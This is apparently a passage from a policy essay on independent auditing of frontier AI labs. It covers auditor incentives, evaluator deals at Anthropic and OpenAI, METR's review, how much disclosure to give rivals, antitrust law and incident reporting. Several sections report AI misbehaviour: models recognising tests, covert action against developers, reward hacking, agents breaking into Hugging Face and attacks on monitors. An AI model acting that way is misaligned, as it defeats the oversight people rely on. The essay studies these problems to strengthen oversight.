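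Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

The finding that auditors skew their reports in favor of clients who choose and pay them probably applies to AI labs too, but the remedy is harder to copy. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of interchangeable auditors, whereas there are only a few frontier labs and a few organizations able to evaluate them, each with its own speciality. Random assignment might send a biology specialist to check cybersecurity. Gujarat's plants also faced a regulator that could punish them, and the Accord has no such regulator.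 The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show whether the pooled fund, the random assignment or the repeat measurements mattered most. The fund and the repeat measurements would both be feasible with only a handful of labs.

In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) studied what happens when people know the date of an inspection. Some American air-quality monitors take a reading only once every six days, on a schedule the government publishes in advance. Daily satellite measurements showed that the air near these monitors was about 1.6% more polluted on the days when they were off. Cities were also more likely to issue public air-quality warnings on monitored days, so local officials may have helped reduce pollution on those days.

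A gap of 1.6% is small, but a whole city has to coordinate to produce it, and a single lab could prepare for an announced inspection much more easily. As Kaplan warned, the model itself may also detect the inspection. In November 2026 three METR researchers had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. Unannounced checks and continuing access help with a lab that prepares for inspections, but if the model can recognise an inspection, the auditor needs tests that look like the model's ordinary work, or records of that work.

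The third study shows the value of records that the audited party doesn't control. Kleven and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, worked with the Danish tax authority on a random sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers and had half of them thoroughly audited. People understated income by about 0.3% when an employer or bank had also reported it to the authority, and by around 40% when only they reported it. Letters threatening an audit the following year raised the income people reported themselves but barely changed the income that employers and banks also reported.

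Most safety testing at AI labs resembles income that only the taxpayer reports. A lab could make some of it more like income that an employer reports if outside testers filed their results directly with the trade body before the lab saw them, or if cloud companies reported the lab's chip time. But a Danish employer has little reason to help one worker cheat and would need many people to keep quiet, while an evaluator that needs a lab's permission to keep working has more reason to be accommodating. The Danish study also counts only the evasion that auditors could detect, so people may have hidden more.

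### Who pays the evaluators and who chooses them

Anthropic and OpenAI brought in outside evaluators before the Accord's end-of-December deadline, and their terms keep the evaluator separate from the lab to different degrees.

Anthropic announced in September that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate Anthropic's models from inside the company, through Accenture's AI business, Faculty. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly for now, but thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", an arrangement similar to the one used in Gujarat.

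METR funds its own team at Anthropic. The team has six people, who get company hardware and office space along with their employee-like access, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents and its practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly question them. Less trusted evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

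OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their roles. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models while they train, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

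| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | What the evaluator may publish | Can the lab end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic, for now | Anthropic | Less than METR; details unsettled | Yes; no law requires it |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic provides free use of its models | Anthropic | Its findings, subject to redactions | Yes; no law requires it |
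| Four assessors at OpenAI | METR takes no payment; assessors disclose conflicts of interest | OpenAI | Reports, subject to disclosure periods | Yes; these are pilots |

In every row, the lab chooses its evaluator and can let the arrangement lapse. Critics worry about this more than about who pays the evaluator. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change this.

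Accenture has the most obvious conflict of interest, since another part of the firm promotes the use of Anthropic's products to businesses. On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter arguing that independent evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs they evaluate and should take no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture seems to fail the first condition. Anthropic's best answer is that the deal isn't exclusive and that Anthropic expects labs to work with several evaluators at once, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

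David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months, so it could afford to lose a client. Losing access to the companies' models would be harder for it, and METR has itself disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

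OpenAI's pilot drew a different complaint, that outsiders weren't getting the employee-level access Altman had promised. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), HeadTopics' copy of an NPR story, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to staff, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. That would discourage an employee who knew a test had never been run from telling Apollo.

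OpenAI answered that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to invite them, but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

Even good access doesn't help if nobody has time to use it. Amodei had cited bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees, as a precedent. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell objects that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners with decades of practice, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". His objection is fair if the job is to review everything. Six people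 could re-run a random sample of 20 tests, but they would have little time left for anything else.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most complete outside examination of a lab so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It assessed how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of that was due to AI, not whether the company had run its safety tests. But it was a serious trial of what an outsider can find out and publish.

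Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's work inside Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

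Access to a company's private information can settle whether it has reported something truthfully. METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. It agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development. A rival reading only the public report couldn't have discovered this understatement.

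Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could freely state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe in general terms what they covered. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR admitted that the report isn't transparent enough about its evidence, so the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than it should.

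Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but wrote that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might give other labs "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse. Publishing evidence about which research methods work could indeed speed up the race. The argument is much weaker for safety tests, because a record that a lab ran a particular test on a certain date gives a competitor nothing to copy.

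The redactions matter less if a second evaluator can see what the first one saw. In Gujarat, independent engineers repeated the auditors' measurements, but nobody has repeated METR's. Anthropic could let another evaluator read the unredacted report and say publicly whether it agreed, without making any more confidential information public.

Anthropic also controlled what METR reviewed. Partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. An auditor is only partly independent if the company can remove part of the audit midway, even if the rest of the report is honest. METR disclosed the change. It also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

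### A standards body, and standards for auditors

A shared testing body could stop labs from choosing their own examiners. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report from September that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation, funded by member fees, that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency. It employs its own examiners and can fine firms or expel them from the industry.

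An AI body built like FINRA would come close to the Gujarat reforms. All the labs would pay into one fund, and the body would decide who examined which lab, so no lab could dismiss an examiner for an unwelcome finding. Much of this depends on labs having to join, as brokers who deal with the public must in practice. If labs could resign, the body would have to keep its largest members happy. Its fees would also come mostly from the few companies it examined, so government supervision would matter more than it does for FINRA, which has thousands of members.

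Elon Musk has suggested that the labs test one another's models, including those of three or four Chinese companies. Unlike a lab testing its own model, a rival has a strong incentive to find faults. But it also has a reason to exaggerate them, and it would get an early look at a competitor's product. A neutral body could keep both the rival and the lab honest by re-checking results at random.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change what companies do without other tools, including common measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix the faults. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, now wants legislation that covers testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, whose supporters want to make outside evaluators compulsory.

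The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on auditing standards, has tried to define what counts as an audit. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues define it as a rigorous outside check of a company's safety and security claims, using secure access to non-public information. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, which is close to the best that evaluators do now. The highest is continuous checking designed to hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor, which they don't think anyone can yet provide.

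Levels like these would help a rival interpret an audit. Two labs could each announce that an independent auditor had approved their testing, even if one auditor had read documents for two weeks and the other had spent a year inside the company with the power to re-run any test. The levels don't specify who pays the auditor or who can dismiss it, so a trade body that adopted them would also need rules for that.

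Some people mistook METR's early informal evaluations for audits, and METR explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it didn't yet have formal arrangements with any lab. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was more thorough, since Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. But METR acknowledged that its practices wouldn't have been robust to a developer trying to game the review. A rival would want much more assurance than that before giving up a month's lead.

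### Whether the tests are good enough to audit

Many evaluators doubt that today's tests can support the claims that labs base on them. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems well, and that results become less reliable as systems become more complex. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said it is hard to draw conclusions from results beyond the specific settings of a test. Even if an auditor confirms that a lab ran such a test and reported it honestly, people may still misjudge how safe the model is.

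Defenders of the tests, including Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, usually reply that they are still among the best evidence available. Mallen himself thinks the evidence is now fairly strong that current models aren't gaming their tasks in pursuit of some very long-term goal. Evaluators can also test a safeguard by attacking it, which depends less on guessing how a model will behave. In October, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research reported finding several new vulnerabilities during three weeks of attacks on the system OpenAI uses to watch its internal AI agents for misbehaviour. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

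In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, says it is too early to talk about verification because the labs' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to confirm or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy what works, outside scientists could dispute the conclusions, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the labs.

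Her objection applies most strongly to broad claims, such as "the risk of losing control of this model is very low". It applies less to narrow claims that an auditor can check now, such as that a lab ran 20 named tests on a particular model over ten working days. Publishing everything would also weaken the tests, because a lab that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass them. When METR investigated OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, it published its methods but kept its prompts private. A trade body could publish each test's subject and scoring rules, and keep a changing set of questions secret for the auditor to use when re-running the tests.

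## Choosing how much rivals should be shown

An auditor who has checked the labs' test records could give rivals a single number, the whole file, or something in between. Rivals need enough detail to know whether the others are following the shared practice. But each lab wants to reveal as little as possible, and competition law limits what competitors may tell one another.

### Four levels of detail

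In the earlier example, five labs each owe 20 tests a quarter, and the published total is 88. Suppose A, B and C ran all 20, D ran 19, and E ran nine.

If the trade body publishes only the total, A faces the 455 possible ways of dividing the missing tests among its rivals.

An unattributed distribution lists every lab's figure without names, here 20, 20, 20, 19 and 9. By removing its own 20, A learns that its rivals ran 20, 20, 19 and 9 tests. There are only 12 ways to match those figures to the four labs. A knows that one rival skipped more than half its tests while the others ran almost all of theirs, so it can rule out a general decline or a fault in shared software. It still lacks identifiability, because it can't tell which rival ran only 9. Some distributions reveal more than the labs intended. If all four rivals had run 17 tests, A would know every rival's figure. If the list showed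 how much compute each lab used for safety, most people could guess which lab had the largest number.

A verified pass or fail shows whether each named lab passed, but not its figures. With a pass mark of 16 tests, A sees that E failed and the others passed, but not whether E ran 15 tests or none. At the 5% rate of accidental misses used earlier, a lab that complies would fail only about once in 400 quarters. However, a lab that deliberately skipped three tests every quarter would still pass about 79% of the time.

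A full attributed record shows which lab ran which test, on which model, when, and with what result. Lab A might learn that Lab E skipped eleven tests on its newest model in the week before customers got it. A would also learn what E's models can do and how quickly E works. Under the testing rule, labs must register a model as soon as it passes a compute threshold, so a rival with access to the register would know about every large training run long before release.

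| What the auditor publishes | What A learns about its rivals | What the rivals expose |
|---|---|---|
| Industry total | They missed twelve tests between them | Almost nothing about any one lab |
| Unattributed distribution | One of the four missed eleven | Figures that outsiders may match to unusual labs |
| Pass or fail for each lab | E fell short; B, C and D didn't | The name of a lab that failed |
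| Full attributed record | What E skipped, on which model, and when | Release plans, model capabilities, working methods |

A list of passes names the labs that passed but omits the numbers in the distribution, so it isn't simply a more detailed version of it. An auditor could publish both.

### Experiments on seeing what others give

Economists have used public goods games to study how such choices affect cooperation. Each player receives some money every round and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot, often by two, and shares it equally among the players. If four people play and the pot is doubled, each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to every player, so the group gains a dollar but the contributor loses 50 cents. A safety practice that slows one lab down but lowers the risk for everyone has a similar structure.

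Fiala and Suetens (2017), in *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games*, combined 71 studies of this game, with 5,565 participants, and compared them by what participants could see between rounds. They did the same for 18 studies of oligopoly games, in which participants act as competing firms that choose prices or output. Cooperation in these games means collusion, which they measured on a scale where zero is the outcome theory predicts for selfish firms and one is the outcome that maximises the firms' joint profit.

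| What players could see | Change in share of money contributed | Change in degree of collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Each member's choice | +6 percentage points | +0.49 |
| The group's total | −2 points (indistinguishable from zero) | +0.41 |
| Each member's earnings | −12 points | −0.64 |

These figures adjust for the other kinds of information shown and for features of the game, such as how much a contribution returns. Without those adjustments, no kind of information had a statistically significant effect on contributions. The six-point gain from seeing individual choices is modest compared with the average contribution, which was about 40% of a player's money.

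The apparent benefit of showing totals in the oligopoly column is fragile. Fiala and Suetens worried that journals prefer to publish experiments in which information matters, so they repeated the analysis without the studies designed to test whether it does. The benefit of totals disappeared, and in one version showing them was significantly harmful. Showing earnings was still harmful in the repeated analysis.

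Showing earnings may do harm because players copy whoever earned the most, and in these games that is the person who contributed least. This fits the finding that showing earnings made no difference in the first round, when players hadn't yet seen anyone to copy. For labs, the equivalent would be a report showing how many weeks each one saved by testing less, or how many customers it won. A trade body doesn't need to publish that, though rivals can work out some of it from release dates. Players in these studies couldn't talk to each other. Fiala and Suetens mention an experiment in which firms that could talk colluded more when they saw each other's profits, so the harm may not carry over to labs that meet regularly.

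The meta-analysis doesn't separate choices shown with names from choices shown without them. *Feedback in Voluntary Contribution Mechanisms* (Croson, 2001) tested choices shown without names. Half of its 48 participants, in groups of four, saw only their group's total contribution. The rest also saw the other three members' contributions, listed from smallest to largest. Average contributions over the whole experiment did not differ significantly, although a gap opened in the second of two ten-round games. But the groups that saw the list differed more from one another. In those groups, more people gave everything and more gave nothing, apparently because each group settled on its own norm. There were only six groups in each condition, so the difference in spread is suggestive at best.

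Guo (2023), in *Doing Good in the Digital World*, ran a larger experiment with 308 people at Columbia University, who stayed in the same groups of four for 32 rounds. Some groups saw only totals. In others, each member had an identifier (a photograph, a cartoon avatar or a random three-digit number), and the screen listed everyone's contributions after each round. Half of these conditions showed each contribution under its contributor's identifier, while the other half sorted contributions from highest to lowest, so nobody could tell who had made which.

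People gave their entire allowance 16.6% of the time when they saw only totals, 38.6% when they saw unattributed contributions, and 62.3% when they saw who had given what. The increase from 38.6% to 62.3% is the better evidence, because only attribution changed. The groups that saw only totals also had no identifiers, so identifiers may account for some of the rise from 16.6% to 38.6%. That might also explain why Croson, whose participants had no identifiers, found no gain from an unattributed list. Labs already know who the other members of their group are, so Guo's version matches their situation more closely.

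In the laboratory, identifying people by a random number worked as well as identifying them by a photograph. Nobody could use the number to recognise a person outside the laboratory, so fear of later embarrassment can't explain the effect. A trade body might do the same by publishing figures for "Lab 1" to "Lab 5" and keeping each lab's number fixed from quarter to quarter. With so few labs, though, rivals would probably work out which was which as soon as one of them had an unusual quarter.

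Guo also describes an earlier experiment by Samek and Sheremeta in which identifying only the two lowest contributors, by name and photograph, raised contributions as much as identifying everyone. That is encouraging for a pass-or-fail list, where rivals mainly learn which labs fell short.

### When a rival's bad conduct is visible

Showing individual choices can also spread bad behaviour. In Guo's experiment, people gave less after a round in which another member had given nothing, but only if they could see individual contributions rather than just totals.

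Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, give an idea of how much a total can conceal. They put 236 participants into groups of three people and a computer program, which they described to some groups as a human and to others as an AI. Depending on the group, the program gave everything, gave nothing, or matched the previous round's average. Participants saw only the group's total and their own payoff. They gave more after rounds in which the others had given more, but neither the program's strategy nor its label made a significant difference to what they gave.

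Mutzner and colleagues think the program had less influence because the total blended its behaviour with that of the two other humans. This is plausible, but they set out to study how people treat AI partners, and no group saw individual contributions. We therefore can't tell from their experiment whether participants would have reacted to a player who visibly gave nothing.

In the experiment closest to the labs' situation, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants raced in pairs, choosing between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development in each round. Safe moved a player forward one step. Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff, but each Unsafe choice raised their own chance of a setback if they won or tied the race. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version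 of the game. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. Players behaved no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk, measured separately, didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds by about 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this effect was significant in only some versions of the analysis.

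This result came from a search of the data after the main predictions had failed, so it may be due to chance, and someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it. Players in the game also bore only their own risk, whereas a disaster caused by one lab could hurt every lab. Still, how players responded to a rival's risk-taking agrees with much earlier research on conditional cooperation. Every player saw what the opponent had done, so the experiment can't show whether people would have behaved more safely with less information.

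These experiments suggest that detailed information makes people respond more strongly to one another. That helps if most of the group is cooperating and hurts if several members are not, which would explain the differences between Croson's groups. The labs would do better to start publishing individual results when compliance is high, because a first report showing that three of the five labs had failed might persuade the other two to stop complying.

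All this evidence comes from people playing for small sums for about an hour. A lab has lawyers, investors and a reputation, and might care much more about appearing on a list of failures. It also has far more to gain from secretly getting a month ahead than a student has from keeping 20 tokens.

### The case for showing less

Some groups do better when members can't tell who did what. Hugh-Jones and Reinstein (2014), in *Exclude the bad actors or learn about the group*, explain this by differences in members' motives. If people know the group will punish anyone who gives too little, selfish members give as much as generous ones, so nobody learns who can be trusted once punishment is no longer possible.

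An experiment in Jena, Germany, tested the idea on 150 people in groups of five. Three members of each group played a small public goods game, and the other two could then vote to exclude one of the three. Everyone still in the group then played a larger game, with no further chance of exclusion. In some groups the voters knew how much each player had given, while in others they saw the amounts without names and could only exclude someone at random.

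When names were visible, a player who gave nothing in the small game had a 72% chance of being excluded, and one who gave the maximum had a 5% chance. These players gave more in the small game than those in the anonymous groups, an average of 2.42 units against 2.14, but less in the larger game, 2.89 against 4.34. Anonymous giving was also a much better predictor of what a person gave later. It accounted for 31% of the variation, compared with 3% when the group could see names.

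A rival might therefore learn more about a lab's real attitude to safety from tests the lab could have skipped unnoticed. This would matter in an emergency, for example if a lab were close to a breakthrough so valuable that no penalty could restrain it. But the argument fits routine safety tests badly. In the experiment, the small game mattered little except as a source of information, and anonymity reduced giving in it by about 12%. For labs, the routine tests are the point of the agreement. A model that has had its biology tests is safer than one that hasn't, even if the lab ran them only to avoid appearing on a list. The experiment also compared showing names with showing the distribution without names, so it doesn't support publishing only a total.

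In *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (2018), Sugaya and Wolitzky show that more information about rivals can also help a firm cheat, because a firm that knows exactly what its rivals are doing can pick the most profitable moment. In their model, firms agree to stay out of one another's home markets, and a firm that can't see conditions in a rival's market finds it harder to judge when to invade it. Economists had usually assumed that cartels benefit from seeing each member's prices and sales, because that makes cheating easier to detect, but several real cartels took deliberate steps to hide this information from their own members.

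This argument applies to some safety information. If A knew that B had just begun two weeks of testing, A would know it was a good time to rush out its own model. The same goes for advance notice of a rival's training run or a fortnightly breakdown of its compute. The argument doesn't apply to a statement, made after B's model is on sale, that B completed the agreed tests. The labs can therefore get most of the benefit of privacy by delaying publication and leaving out future plans, while still naming any lab that fell short.

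For the testing rule, it is probably best to publish each lab's pass or fail by name after release, along with the test counts without lab names. Rivals would then know which labs to question. The counts would help them judge whether labs were exploiting slack in the pass mark, because several labs at exactly 16 tests would suggest that they were doing the minimum. Compute figures are more sensitive, so an auditor could certify that a lab's safety share was above an agreed floor while keeping the size of its fleet and the full breakdown confidential.

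### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal "per se", without weighing their benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A sensible exchange of safety data should come under the rule of reason, but a lab can't be sure of winning a case, which would be long and expensive.

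Regulators worry that shared data can help a cartel enforce its rules. The oligopoly experiments partly support this concern, since players colluded more when they could see individual firms' choices. Aggregate figures are legally safer because they make it hard for members to tell who broke an agreement, but this also makes them less useful to the labs.

For many years, guidance from the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described harmless exchanges of information in the health care industry. Hospitals could take part in a survey of prices or wages without fear of prosecution if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each published statistic combined data from at least five providers. No provider could account for more than 25% of a statistic, and it had to be impossible to identify any individual provider's figures. The agencies withdrew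 the guidance in 2023. Five frontier labs would have just met the minimum number, but they would have failed the 25% test for any total dominated by one or two of them, which is likely for compute.

Sharing information through a trade body doesn't remove the antitrust risk. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reviews recent cases over pricing software that several competitors use. Two American appeals courts focused on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. Claims could go ahead if it did, but not if it handled each customer's data separately. Britain's competition authority opened an investigation in February 2026 into whether big hotel chains shared information through a common data provider. The European Commission can act against an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement.

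A body that pooled unpublished test counts would resemble these arrangements in form. The important difference is the kind of data shared. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes between kinds of data using a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Sharing information about prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans is more likely to raise them. Mondaq adds that the statement doesn't necessarily cover coordination on the pace of AI development, model capabilities or release dates.

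The number of agreed tests a lab completed last quarter is close to the technical side of that line. A full attributed record would cross it, because it includes capabilities and release plans. A disclosure of compute allocation falls in between, since how a lab divides compute between research and serving customers is partly business strategy. Labs take less risk if each publishes such a figure on its own initiative than if they agree to share it privately with one another.

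The antitrust risk grows if the labs agree on what to do with the information. Felstead considers a scheme, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which every lab hires the same auditor and promises to pause some of its work if the auditor reports that any lab's model has failed its tests. One lab's failed test would then reduce the other labs' output, which looks like an agreement to restrict output. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests would give the labs an arguable case for having the agreement judged under the rule of reason. A pause required by statute would not break antitrust law.

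### What protection the labs would need

Labs disagree about whether they need a government waiver to discuss safety with each other. Amodei asked the government in September for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A few days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

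Officials have mostly sided with Lehane. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes FTC chair Andrew Ferguson saying "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption. He thinks they are seeking barriers against smaller competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made the same complaint. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law is adequate and has offered a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern.

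A statement by the FTC that it sees nothing wrong would not protect a lab from lawsuits by state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a new lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading AI developers to slow the technology down.

The available protections differ in strength:

- **A business review.** A lab can describe a planned arrangement to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would object. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, calls this the more onerous route, since labs would have to ask about each proposal.
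- **New guidelines.** The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. By July 2026 they were working on replacements, according to U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Felstead wants these to include an explicit safe harbour for safety research.
- **The National Cooperative Research and Production Act.** This law guarantees the rule of reason for qualifying joint research and limits plaintiffs to their actual losses, where antitrust plaintiffs can normally claim three times as much. It excludes agreements that restrict output, so it wouldn't cover a joint pause unless Congress amended it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* also concludes that existing safe harbours give only partial protection.
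- **A specific exemption.** A 2015 law already exempts companies that share information about cyber threats. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed something similar for AI, covering information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract material from American labs.

Schnabel and Crane's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) supports legislation, arguing that uncertainty about antitrust law could deter legitimate collaboration. In September, Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported that some senators had tried to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill. The debate continued in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of experts whether safety cooperation needed any special protection.

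The labs probably don't need an antitrust exemption to have an independent auditor publish a list of passes and fails after release. They would still be sensible to get a business review first, if only because a favourable letter would help in a private suit. A law like the Banks–Schiff bill would help them share information about dangerous incidents as they happen. They would need a statute to agree to slow down whenever a rival's model fails a test.

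### California's anonymised incident reports

When a law requires companies to report to the government, the government can decide what competitors see. Under California's SB 53, developers of frontier models have had to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services since January 2026, normally within 15 days of discovering them. From January 2027 the office must produce an annual report containing only anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, and it must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The first report hasn't appeared yet.

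The report may not contain much. The law's definition of an incident covers, for example, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so an incident like that would count only if it met the test for deception. If the first report records two incidents, a lab that reported one would know there was one other, and newspaper coverage might well identify it. The anonymity would then protect only the labs whose incidents had stayed out of the news.

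A higher number of reported incidents could mean that labs had more accidents, or that they had become better at noticing and reporting them. The auditor can identify missed safety tests from a list of what each lab was required to do, but nobody has a list of the incidents a lab should have reported, so the state depends heavily on labs' willingness to report them.

Anonymity suits incident reports better than test results, because a lab that expected to see its name in an annual league table would have a reason to define its incidents narrowly. American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs, rather than to the regulator that licenses them. The state could still make the report more useful without naming any labs, for instance by saying how many labs reported incidents, what kinds of failure occurred, and whether the developer or an outsider found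 them.

Congress could still change the arrangement through the FRONTIER Act, which would originally have limited state rules on incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan, the sponsor who wants stronger state laws to stand, published an outline of that change on 19 November. Nobody had released the full revised text by the end of the month. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new session begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and California's first report will fall due in the meantime.

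### Computing a total without collecting the figures

A trade body that holds every lab's records is a target for hackers, and each lab has to trust it not to leak. Labs can instead use cryptography to calculate a joint figure without giving their own numbers to anyone.

The simplest method is called secret sharing. Suppose three labs ran 20, 19 and 9 tests and want to know only the total. They agree to count in a circle from 0 to 99, so that 100 becomes 0 again. The lab with 20 picks two random numbers, say 61 and 47, and then chooses the third, 12, so that the three add up to 120, which is 20 on the circle. It keeps 61 and sends one of the other numbers to each rival. The other labs split their figures in the same way:

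| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Sum on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure | 61 | 47 | 12 | 20 |
| B's figure | 12 | 58 | 49 | 19 |
| C's figure | 35 | 90 | 84 | 9 |
| Sum on the circle | 8 | 95 | 45 | 48 |

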